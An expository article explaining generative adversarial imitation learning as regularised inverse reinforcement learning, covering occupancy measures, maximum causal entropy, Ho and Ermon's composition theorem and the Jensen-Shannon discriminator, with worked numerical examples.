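# Generative adversarial imitation learning as inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward from expert behaviour

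## The problem: from demonstrations to a policy and a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an artificial agent to behave like an expert, using only recordings of the expert. A classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent learns to act so that the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived the method from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring from observed behaviour a reward under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. GAIL can clearly produce an agent that acts well, but how much it reveals about the expert's reward is harder to say and depends on what the reward will be used for.

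### States, actions and occupancy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment draws the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the current state and action. The model also has a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

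In imitation learning, the learner is given demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions, but no reward. In GAIL, the learner can also act in the environment.

To compare a learner with an expert it helps to summarise a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure does this:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

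As an example, a cart starts in a corridor, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. At each step in the corridor, it drives to a dock with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. Once docked, it waits forever. The probability that it is still in the corridor after $t$ steps is $0.4^t$. Discounting multiplies this by $0.5^t$ to give $0.2^t$, which sums to 1.25 over all $t$. Multiplying 1.25 by the policy's action probabilities gives an occupancy of 0.75 for driving in the corridor and 0.5 for waiting there. The occupancy measure always sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 here, so waiting at the dock has the remaining 0.75.

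If each step in the corridor costs 1 and the dock is free, the cart's expected discounted cost is 1.25, found by multiplying the occupancy measure by the costs and summing. We can also recover the policy from the measure, since dividing 0.75 by 1.25 gives back the 0.6. Ho and Ermon rely on both facts. Two agents with the same occupancy measure follow the same policy in every state they visit, and they have the same expected cost under any cost function. Matching the expert's occupancy measure is therefore a sound way to copy the expert, even when its costs are unknown.

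### Copying, reusing and understanding

The least demanding goal in learning from demonstrations is a policy that imitates the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, although the algorithm may never recover that reward. It uses IRL as a means of finding a policy, so any reward that leads to good enough behaviour will do.

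Other users want a reward they can optimise again in a new setting. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that small changes to the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, likewise distinguish learning how an expert acts from learning why. A reward is useful in route planning, for example, because a record of past trips would be little help to a traveller with a new destination. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, then used it to recommend routes, improving global route quality by 16–24%.

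The most demanding aim is to learn what the expert values. Economists have pursued it for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so past data offer little direct evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danes want from their cars and simulated a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol. Most citizens were better off in the simulation. This conclusion depends on estimating their preferences correctly, because a different reward that produced the same purchases would not reliably show who gains.

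### Cloning the expert

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. It uses no reward, and the learner does not need to interact with the environment during training.

The weakness of behavioural cloning is that the learner's own actions determine which states it meets next. Recordings of a careful driver contain very few examples of steering back from the verge, so a cloned policy that drifts towards the verge has little data on how to correct itself and is likely to drift further. Statisticians call this mismatch between training inputs and later inputs covariate shift. Suppose a cloned policy errs on 1% of steps while it stays in familiar states, and never recovers after its first error. Over 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. If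 the policy recovered immediately after every error, the expected number would be 1. Real tasks fall somewhere between, depending on how easy it is to recover from an error.

Ho and Ermon conclude that behavioural cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. They argue that IRL avoids compounding errors because a cost function ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting single decisions. Part of the protection surely also comes from running the policy in the environment, since the learner then visits the states its own mistakes lead to and the cost function scores it there.

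### Why a reward, and which one

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one use Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to write down. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two aims: acquiring skilled behaviour and finding the reward that a natural system is optimising. They also characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

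Very many rewards make the expert optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward that makes the expert optimal and also does well on a further criterion, such as clearly separating good policies from bad ones.

Abbeel and Ng instead described each state-action pair by a list of features $f(s,a)$, numbers such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top f(s,a)$ with unknown weights $\theta$. If the learner's expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's, both earn the same expected discounted reward for every $\theta$, so the learner can match the expert's performance without knowing the weights.

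Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this leaves two ambiguities. Many policies produce the same feature totals, and each policy is optimal for many rewards. They addressed these with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that fits the constraints, because any other would add a preference that the data do not support.

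Entropy settles the choice of policy but only narrows the choice of reward, although *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) introduces it as a way to break ties between rewards. Under the entropy model, a zero reward predicts an agent that picks actions at random, so an expert who clearly favours some actions rules it out. Different rewards can still predict exactly the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping produces a family of such rewards by adding a term that cancels along a path except at its ends.

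### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

The 2008 paper measured entropy over whole paths. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced this with causal entropy, which in the discounted setting is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} -\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Each term measures the randomness of one choice given what the agent knows when it chooses. The entropy is called "causal" because no term conditions on later states, which the agent cannot yet know. Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy with the largest $H(\pi)$ among those that match the expert's feature totals. The weights $\theta$ are the multipliers that enforce this matching, which is why they can be read as a reward.

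The resulting policy has a neat form. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing well afterwards, and $V(s)$ for the value of being in $s$, with the entropy still to come counted in both. Then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)$$

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, $V(s)$ is the largest $Q(s,a)$, and the log-sum-exp smooths that maximum. The third line is a softmax, so each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. For example, two actions worth 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The state is then worth 2.31, which is the average action value of 1.73 plus the entropy of the choice, 0.58. With an entropy weight $\lambda$ in front of $H(\pi)$,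 the policy becomes $\exp((Q-V)/\lambda)$ and $V$ becomes $\lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q/\lambda)$, so when $\lambda$ is small the policy is close to the ordinary optimal one.

Even in a deterministic environment, the soft equations can give different probabilities from a softmax over ordinary optimal values. Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 considered three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes share their first road and then fork. A softmax over ordinary optimal values gives the two first roads equal probability, so the lone route gets 1/2 and the forked routes get 1/4 each. Under the soft equations, if every route has total reward zero and there is no discounting, the fork has value $\log 2$ because two choices remain there. The road to it therefore gets probability 2/3, and each route gets 1/3. Routes with equal total reward are then equally likely, however the roads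 branch.

The algorithm starts with a guess for the weights $\theta$, solves the soft Bellman equations, and runs the resulting policy forward to get its feature totals. It then moves $\theta$ in the direction of the expert's totals minus the learner's, and repeats until the difference vanishes. Gleave and Toyer show that for linear rewards this is the same as maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The likelihood version also works with a neural network as the reward, but the feature-matching justification then no longer applies.

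In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues applied their path-based version to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, against 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time and 77.3% for the softmax on ordinary values. The gain over the softmax is statistically significant but small. The 2010 test gives better evidence about reusing a reward. Its demonstrations were five deliberately noisy runs of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A faithful copy would have hovered just as badly, but the controller that was optimal for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better.

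Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that, given the feature totals and the environment's transition probabilities, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss of any policy used to predict the expert's next action. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action the expert actually took. The guarantee covers predictions of actions but does not show that the recovered reward is correct. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) also uses causal entropy to select a policy, because trajectories do not determine a unique reward.

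Using the softmax also involves an assumption about why experts are inconsistent. Gleave and Toyer treat less rewarding actions as random mistakes, which is convenient for modelling people because no demonstration then has probability zero. Rawat and Rust show that economists reach essentially the same formula by assuming the opposite, that people choose perfectly well but for reasons the observer can only partly see. Which explanation is true hardly matters for predicting the expert's next action, but it matters a good deal for learning what the expert values.

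### A gamble

The change from whole-path entropy to causal entropy matters only in random environments, since the two are equal in deterministic ones. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a whole trajectory into the causal entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good.

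Consider a single choice. A safe option pays 1. A gamble pays 3 or −3 with equal odds, for an average of 0.

Under causal entropy, the safe option is worth 1 and the gamble 0, so the softmax gives the gamble a probability of 27%. If we instead use the entropy of the whole trajectory, while keeping the coin fair, the coin flip adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the value of the gamble and nothing to the safe option. The agent then gambles 42% of the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra term "bonus entropy", and causal entropy excludes it.

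The approximation that Ziebart and colleagues used for random environments in 2008 goes further. It weights each trajectory by the probability of its random outcomes multiplied by the exponential of its reward. The safe option has a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The gamble has a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-3} \approx 10.07$, and nearly all of that comes from the winning branch.

| Model | Probability of gambling |
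|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 27% |
| Entropy of the whole trajectory, coin kept fair | 42% |
| 2008 approximation | 79% |

According to Gleave and Toyer, the last row arises because the model lets the agent choose a lucky outcome, subject to a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Here a win carries a penalty of about 0.69 and a reward of 3, so the modelled agent gains by choosing it, but a real gambler can't secure a win this way.

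The error carries over into the inferred reward. Suppose an expert gambles 27% of the time, and an analyst who knows the gamble's payoffs uses the 2008 approximation to infer the safe option's value to the expert. The analyst would get about 3.3, when the true value is 1. Ziebart and colleagues had stated the assumption behind the approximation, that randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behaviour. The error doesn't affect their taxi results, because they modelled the Pittsburgh roads as deterministic.

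### What GAIL set out to change

The other half of GAIL is the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, originally to produce realistic images. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. Another, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to output the probability $D$ that a given image came from the generator. (Many papers define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the image is real.) Training alternates between updating the generator to lower $D$ on its own images and updating the discriminator to separate the two sources again. If both networks are flexible enough and training goes ideally, the process settles when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. The discriminator can then do no better than output 1/2 for every image. In GAIL, pairs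 of states and actions replace the images, and the policy replaces the generator.

Ho and Ermon had two complaints about the IRL of their day. The first was that it took a lot of computation. Every adjustment of $\theta$ in the procedure above requires the best policy for the current reward. Dynamic programming can find that policy on a road map, but a simulated robot with continuous states and actions and unknown dynamics needs a complete run of reinforcement learning each time. The second complaint was that IRL produces a cost function, which explains the expert's behaviour but does not directly specify how the learner should act. Many researchers judged their IRL algorithms by the quality of the policies that the learned costs produced, and Ho and Ermon asked why one should learn a cost if the policy was the goal. They set out to characterise the policy that IRL followed by reinforcement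 learning would eventually produce, and to train that policy directly.

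## Deriving GAIL from regularised inverse reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon began with the two-stage procedure they hoped to avoid, which infers a cost function from expert behaviour and then trains a policy on that cost. They wrote each stage as an optimisation problem and showed that the final policy also solves a single problem with no cost function. GAIL is one case of that single problem. The derivation uses costs, so lower values are better.

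### Inferring a cost, then a policy

Training a policy on a known cost $c$ means solving

$$\mathrm{RL}(c) = \arg\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ is the expected discounted sum of costs and $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy, so the solution is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $-c$. Inferring the cost from the expert's policy $\pi_E$ means solving

$$\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E) = \arg\max_{c}\; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_{\pi} -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]$$

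The large bracket is the lowest expected cost minus entropy that any policy can reach under $c$. Subtracting the expert's expected cost gives at most $-H(\pi_E)$, because the minimum is over all policies, including the expert's, with equality if and only if the expert is soft-optimal for $c$. Without $\psi$, the problem is therefore a search for costs that make the expert soft-optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such costs are the only solutions, provided at least one exists, and that the same holds when the agent must also respect safety constraints.

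The cost regulariser $\psi$ is a convex penalty on candidate cost functions. The penalty can be infinite, which rules a candidate out. Ho and Ermon needed it because they let $c$ be any function, with one free number for each state-action pair, and a cost this flexible would overfit a finite set of recordings. The choice of $\psi$ also determines which imitation method results.

### Policies as occupancy measures

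The proof requires a convex problem, but expected cost is not in general a convex function of the policy. Take the cart from the corridor example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, and let $p$ be its probability of driving to the dock. Its expected discounted time in the corridor is $2/(1+p)$, which is 1.25 when $p = 0.6$. Its total expected discounted time is always 2, so its time at the dock is $2 - 2/(1+p)$. If each step at the dock costs 1 and the corridor is free, the expected cost is concave in $p$, so minimising it over $p$ is not a convex problem. As a function of the occupancy measure, however, expected cost is $\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, which is linear whatever the costs are.

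We can therefore search over occupancy measures, as long as we know which tables of numbers are occupancy measures of some policy. They are the non-negative tables that satisfy one equation per state, known as the Bellman flow constraints:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

Discounted visits to a state equal the probability $p_0(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. For the corridor, starting there contributes 1 and waiting there adds half of 0.5, for a total of 1.25. For the dock, driving contributes half of 0.75 and waiting at the dock adds half of 0.75, for a total of 0.75.

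Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, gave a short proof that every solution belongs to a policy. Take any $\rho$ that satisfies the constraints and define $\pi(a \mid s)$ as $\rho(s,a)$ divided by the total for state $s$. Multiplying the constraint by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives

$$\rho(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\Big[p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\Big]$$

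The occupancy measure of $\pi$ satisfies the same equations. For a fixed $\pi$ they have only one solution, because the difference between any two solutions is at most $\gamma$ times its own size and so must be zero. So $\rho$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$. The correspondence is not exact in states that the agent never reaches, where the division is 0/0 and the policy can be anything, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out. Such states have no effect on expected cost.

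Because the constraints are linear, any weighted average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. For example, a cart that always drives has occupancies of 1 for driving, 0 for waiting in the corridor and 1 at the dock. Averaging these equally with the original cart's gives 0.875, 0.25 and 0.875, which belong to a cart that drives with probability 7/9. Averaging the two carts' driving probabilities would instead give 0.8.

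Entropy also behaves well. If $\rho(s)$ stands for the total occupancy of state $s$ over all actions, causal entropy becomes

$$\bar H(\rho) = \sum_{s} \rho(s) \log \rho(s) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a) \log \rho(s,a)$$

and Ho and Ermon proved that it is strictly concave, so mixing two different occupancy measures always gives more entropy than the average of their entropies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later extended this from entropy to every strictly convex penalty on the policy's action probabilities.

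### The composition theorem

One more definition is necessary. The convex conjugate of $\psi$ is

$$\psi^*(x) = \sup_{c}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)$$

Put $x = \rho_\pi - \rho_E$, the learner's occupancy measure minus the expert's. The sum is then the extra cost that the learner incurs compared with the expert under $c$. So $\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)$ is the largest extra cost that any cost function can assign to the learner, after subtracting the penalty on that cost function. Ho and Ermon's central result is that

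$$\mathrm{RL}\big(\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\big) = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) - H(\pi)$$

In words, inferring a cost and then training on it gives the policy that minimises a certain distance to the expert's occupancy measure, minus causal entropy. The proof uses a single function of an occupancy measure and a cost:

$$L(\rho, c) = -\bar H(\rho) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)$$

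1. IRL returns a cost $\tilde c$ that maximises $\min_\rho L(\rho, c)$. This is the IRL problem rewritten with occupancy measures in place of policies.
2. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ returns the $\tilde\rho$ that minimises $L(\rho, \tilde c)$, since the terms without $\rho$ are constants.
3. The right-hand side of the theorem picks a $\rho_A$ that minimises $\max_c L(\rho, c)$, by the definition of the conjugate.
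4. $L$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$, and the set of occupancy measures is convex, closed and bounded. A standard minimax theorem then says that $\min_\rho \max_c L$ equals $\max_c \min_\rho L$.
5. It follows that $L(\rho_A, \tilde c) \le \max_c L(\rho_A, c) = \min_\rho L(\rho, \tilde c) \le L(\rho_A, \tilde c)$. All of these are equal, so $\rho_A$ also minimises $L(\rho, \tilde c)$.
6. Strict concavity of $\bar H$ means that $L(\rho, \tilde c)$ has only one minimiser. Hence $\rho_A = \tilde\rho$, and the two policies are the same.

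The pair $(\rho_A, \tilde c)$ is a saddle point of $L$, which means that changing the occupancy measure alone cannot lower $L$ and changing the cost alone cannot raise it. IRL finds the cost $\tilde c$, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy with occupancy measure $\rho_A$. An algorithm that searches for the saddle point directly can update the cost and the policy together, without solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate cost.

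Entropy makes the optimum unique in step 6, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also credits it with this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with neither an entropy term nor a cost regulariser, IRL may return a cost of zero everywhere, and the second stage could then return any policy.

The theorem describes what the two-stage procedure would do with an arbitrary policy $\pi_E$, and doesn't assume that the expert was minimising a cost. Successful imitation is therefore no evidence that the expert had a cost to recover.

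### Costs as prices

Ho and Ermon show that when $\psi$ is constant, the costs $c(s,a)$ are the Lagrange multipliers in the problem of finding the occupancy measure with the most entropy, subject to $\rho(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$ for every state and action. Each multiplier penalises violations of its constraint. The weights $\theta$ had the same role in maximum causal entropy IRL with features, but there was one multiplier for each feature total rather than one for every state-action pair.

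Suppose the expert drives the cart with probability 0.6 and all rewards start at zero. A cart that only maximises causal entropy drives with probability 0.38, because each further step in the corridor brings another random choice. It accumulates 0.89 discounted steps of waiting in the corridor, compared with the expert's 0.5, so waiting needs a penalty. With a penalty of 0.66 per step of waiting and zero reward for everything else, the soft-optimal cart drives with probability 0.6 and its occupancy measure equals the expert's. These rewards are not unique, since a reward of 1.32 for driving and zero for everything else has the same effect.

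The feature-matching algorithm finds the Lagrange multipliers $\theta$ by repeatedly solving for a policy and then adjusting $\theta$. Gleave and Toyer derive it as dual ascent, a standard method for problems with constraints. Its slow step is finding the best policy for each new $\theta$, which Ho and Ermon complained about.

IRL may also have no solution with finite costs. A soft-optimal policy gives every action positive probability, so if the expert always drives, no finite cost on waiting reproduces its behaviour, and the cost would have to grow without limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this in general, and it matters because recorded experts often never take some of the available actions. Ho and Ermon's theorem starts from a cost that IRL has found, so it does not cover cases where IRL has no solution. The problem on the right-hand side is still well defined in those cases.

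### A constant regulariser: exact matching

A constant $\psi$ places no restriction on the costs. If the learner's occupancy differs from the expert's at any state-action pair, a large enough cost on that pair makes the extra cost arbitrarily large, so $\psi^*$ is infinite. If the occupancies are identical, $\psi^*$ is a constant. The only acceptable policy is therefore one that matches the expert exactly.

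Exact matching is right when the expert's occupancy measure is known, but a learner has only a limited number of recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never occur in them, so their estimated occupancy is zero. To match exactly, the learner must never visit those pairs, although the expert may just not have reached them while being recorded. The state of the simulated humanoid in Ho and Ermon's tests consists of 376 continuous numbers, so a learner will almost never land on a recorded state. Randomness in the environment can even make exact matching impossible. If a transition has two equally likely outcomes and one of them occurred in six of ten recordings, no policy can reproduce the 60%, and the objective is infinite for every policy.

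### Linear costs: apprenticeship learning

Another choice is to allow only costs in some class $\mathcal{C}$. Let $\psi$ be zero for costs in $\mathcal{C}$ and infinite for the rest. Its conjugate is

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]$$

Apprenticeship learning minimises this over policies to find one that does at least as well as the expert under every cost in the class. The earlier algorithms become special cases of the theorem once we add an entropy term to them.

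Abbeel and Ng used weighted sums of features whose weight vector has length at most 1. The learner's excess cost over the expert is greatest when the weight vector points along the difference between their feature totals, and it then equals the Euclidean distance between those totals. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, instead required the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. The worst case then puts all the weight on one feature, so the maximum excess cost is the largest excess on any single feature. Non-negative weights assume that the designer knows whether higher or lower values of each feature are worse.

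With that knowledge, the learner can beat the expert. Syed, Bowling and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator that scored speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One of their experts never left the road, but it drove slowly and hit other cars about once a second. Averaged over 10,000 random weightings of the three scores, this expert had a value of 7.49, while the policy that Syed and Schapire's algorithm learned from its recordings had a value of 9.74. The learned policy drove better than the expert instead of imitating it.

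Imitation can fail badly when the class of costs is small. Suppose the cart's corridor has two lanes, and the expert always keeps left because the right-hand lane is slippery. If the only feature is time spent in the corridor, a learner that picks lanes at random matches the expert's feature total, and the entropy term favours this learner over one that copies the expert. Ho and Ermon use their theorem to explain the failure. The method has to encode the expert's policy as a cost in $\mathcal{C}$ and then recover the policy from that cost, and a poor encoding loses information.

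Abbeel and Ng had already shown that if the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by some residual in each state, their algorithm falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest residual. The constant can be large, since a residual of size $\varepsilon$ can reduce total reward by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. If slipping matters a lot, the residual in the two-lane corridor is large and so is the bound.

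Ho and Ermon's tests of the linear classes gave mixed results. With four recorded runs of a simulated one-legged hopper, Abbeel and Ng's feature matching scored 3,572, about the same as the expert's 3,571. With four recorded runs of a four-legged "ant", it scored −2,052, compared with about −70 for random actions and 4,228 for the expert. This fits the argument that features which suit one task can work very badly for another, although we can't tell from the scores alone whether the features were bad or the training went wrong.

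### The adversarial regulariser

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows very flexible costs, as the constant does, but tolerates small mismatches. They proposed

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(c) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\, g\big(c(s,a)\big), \qquad g(x) = -x - \log(1 - e^x)$$

when every cost is negative, and infinity otherwise. The formula looks arbitrary until we write each cost as $c = \log D$, where $D$ lies between 0 and 1. Substituting $g$ into the definition of the conjugate gives

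$$\psi^*_{\mathrm{GA}}(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_{c<0} \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_\pi - \rho_E\big)c - \rho_E\big(-c - \log(1-e^c)\big)$$

$$= \max_{D} \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a) \log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a) \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

The $-x$ in $g$ cancels the expert's cost. This leaves the standard score for a classifier, or discriminator, that distinguishes the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, where $D$ is its probability that a pair came from the learner. The score adds up the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct source. The discriminator is therefore a cost function in another form, which is why GAIL trains its policy on the cost $\log D$.

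The function $g$ is smallest at a cost of about −0.69, where $D = 1/2$. It rises slowly as the cost becomes more negative and grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. The regulariser therefore heavily penalises a cost function that treats the expert's behaviour as almost certainly the learner's. It does not penalise costs on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

Each pair has its own term in the sum, so we can find the best $D$ one pair at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

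$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}$$

Putting this back into the sum, with $m = (\rho_\pi + \rho_E)/2$, yields

$$\psi^*_{\mathrm{GA}}(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E \,\|\, m) - \frac{2\log 2}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from $q$. Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two divergences the Jensen-Shannon divergence, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, so the best classifier's score is $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ minus a constant. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal, and it never exceeds $2\log 2/(1-\gamma)$.

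The usual definition of the divergence halves the sum, which doubles the relative weight of the entropy term. Many authors also normalise the occupancy measure to sum to 1, as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) does by multiplying it by $1-\gamma$. Normalising rescales the divergence and the entropy term by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between them.

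For a worked case, let the expert be the usual cart and let the learner drive with probability 1/3.

| State and action | Learner $\rho_\pi$ | Expert $\rho_E$ | Best $D$ | Cost $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, drive | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Corridor, wait | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Dock, wait | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The classifier's best score is −2.64 and the constant is −2.77, so the divergence is 0.14. Waiting in the corridor has the highest cost, so a policy step that lowers expected cost makes the learner drive more often, like the expert. The costs then change, because the best $D$ depends on the learner's current behaviour.

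A small divergence also limits how much worse the learner can perform than the expert. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) bounds the gap in expected reward by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the normalised occupancy measures, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward per step and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the table that distance is 0.25, so with rewards between −1 and 1 the gap is at most 1. If each step in the corridor has a reward of −1, the actual gap is 0.25.

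The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only one option. Ho and Ermon's appendix shows how to turn any strictly decreasing convex classification loss into a cost regulariser, and each loss gives a member of the family of f-divergences. The standard logistic loss gives Jensen-Shannon. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argued that Jensen-Shannon is often a poor choice when the expert does a task in several distinct ways. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a learner with limited flexibility may end up steering between the two. Ke and colleagues found that learners imitated such experts more reliably when minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises behaviour the expert never shows.

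Recent theory gives a second justification for cost regularisers, which is that they reduce the amount of data needed. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) combined an entropy-like penalty on the policy with a quadratic penalty on the reward. With $N$ expert trajectories and $K$ episodes of practice, they proved an error bound of order $1/K + 1/N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantees they list for earlier adversarial methods with similarly general function classes require four times the data to halve the error. They measure their own error on the regularised objective rather than on the expert's reward, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method.

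### The weight on entropy

The theorem subtracts $H(\pi)$ with a weight of exactly 1. GAIL's objective has a free weight instead:

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The theorem still covers the objective $\psi^* - \lambda H$ for any positive $\lambda$. Replacing $\psi(c)$ with $\psi(\lambda c)/\lambda$ divides the conjugate by $\lambda$, and minimising $\psi^*/\lambda - H$ is the same as minimising $\psi^* - \lambda H$. IRL then recovers the cost $(\log D)/\lambda$.

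A positive weight also moves the learned policy away from the expert's. Suppose the expert faces a single choice between two actions and takes one of them 90% of the time. The optimal policy takes that action only 65% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 86% with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 90% with $\lambda = 0$. The theorem's weight is therefore a poor default for faithful imitation.

Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the strict concavity that step 6 of the proof relied on. The expert's occupancy measure is still the only one that brings the divergence to zero, so the objective still makes sense. But reinforcement learning on the recovered cost is no longer guaranteed to produce the same policy, since many policies may be equally good under that cost. Ho and Ermon used $\lambda = 0$ on every task except one, so most of their published results come from a method that matches occupancy measures well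 but is less closely connected to IRL than the derivation suggests.

### What neural networks change

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, which Ho and Ermon adopted to avoid technicalities, although their experiments mostly use continuous ones. It also assumes that the cost function is unrestricted, that the policy is unrestricted, and that each optimisation is solved exactly. A practical version of GAIL, which alternates small updates to a discriminator network and a policy network, satisfies none of these last three assumptions.

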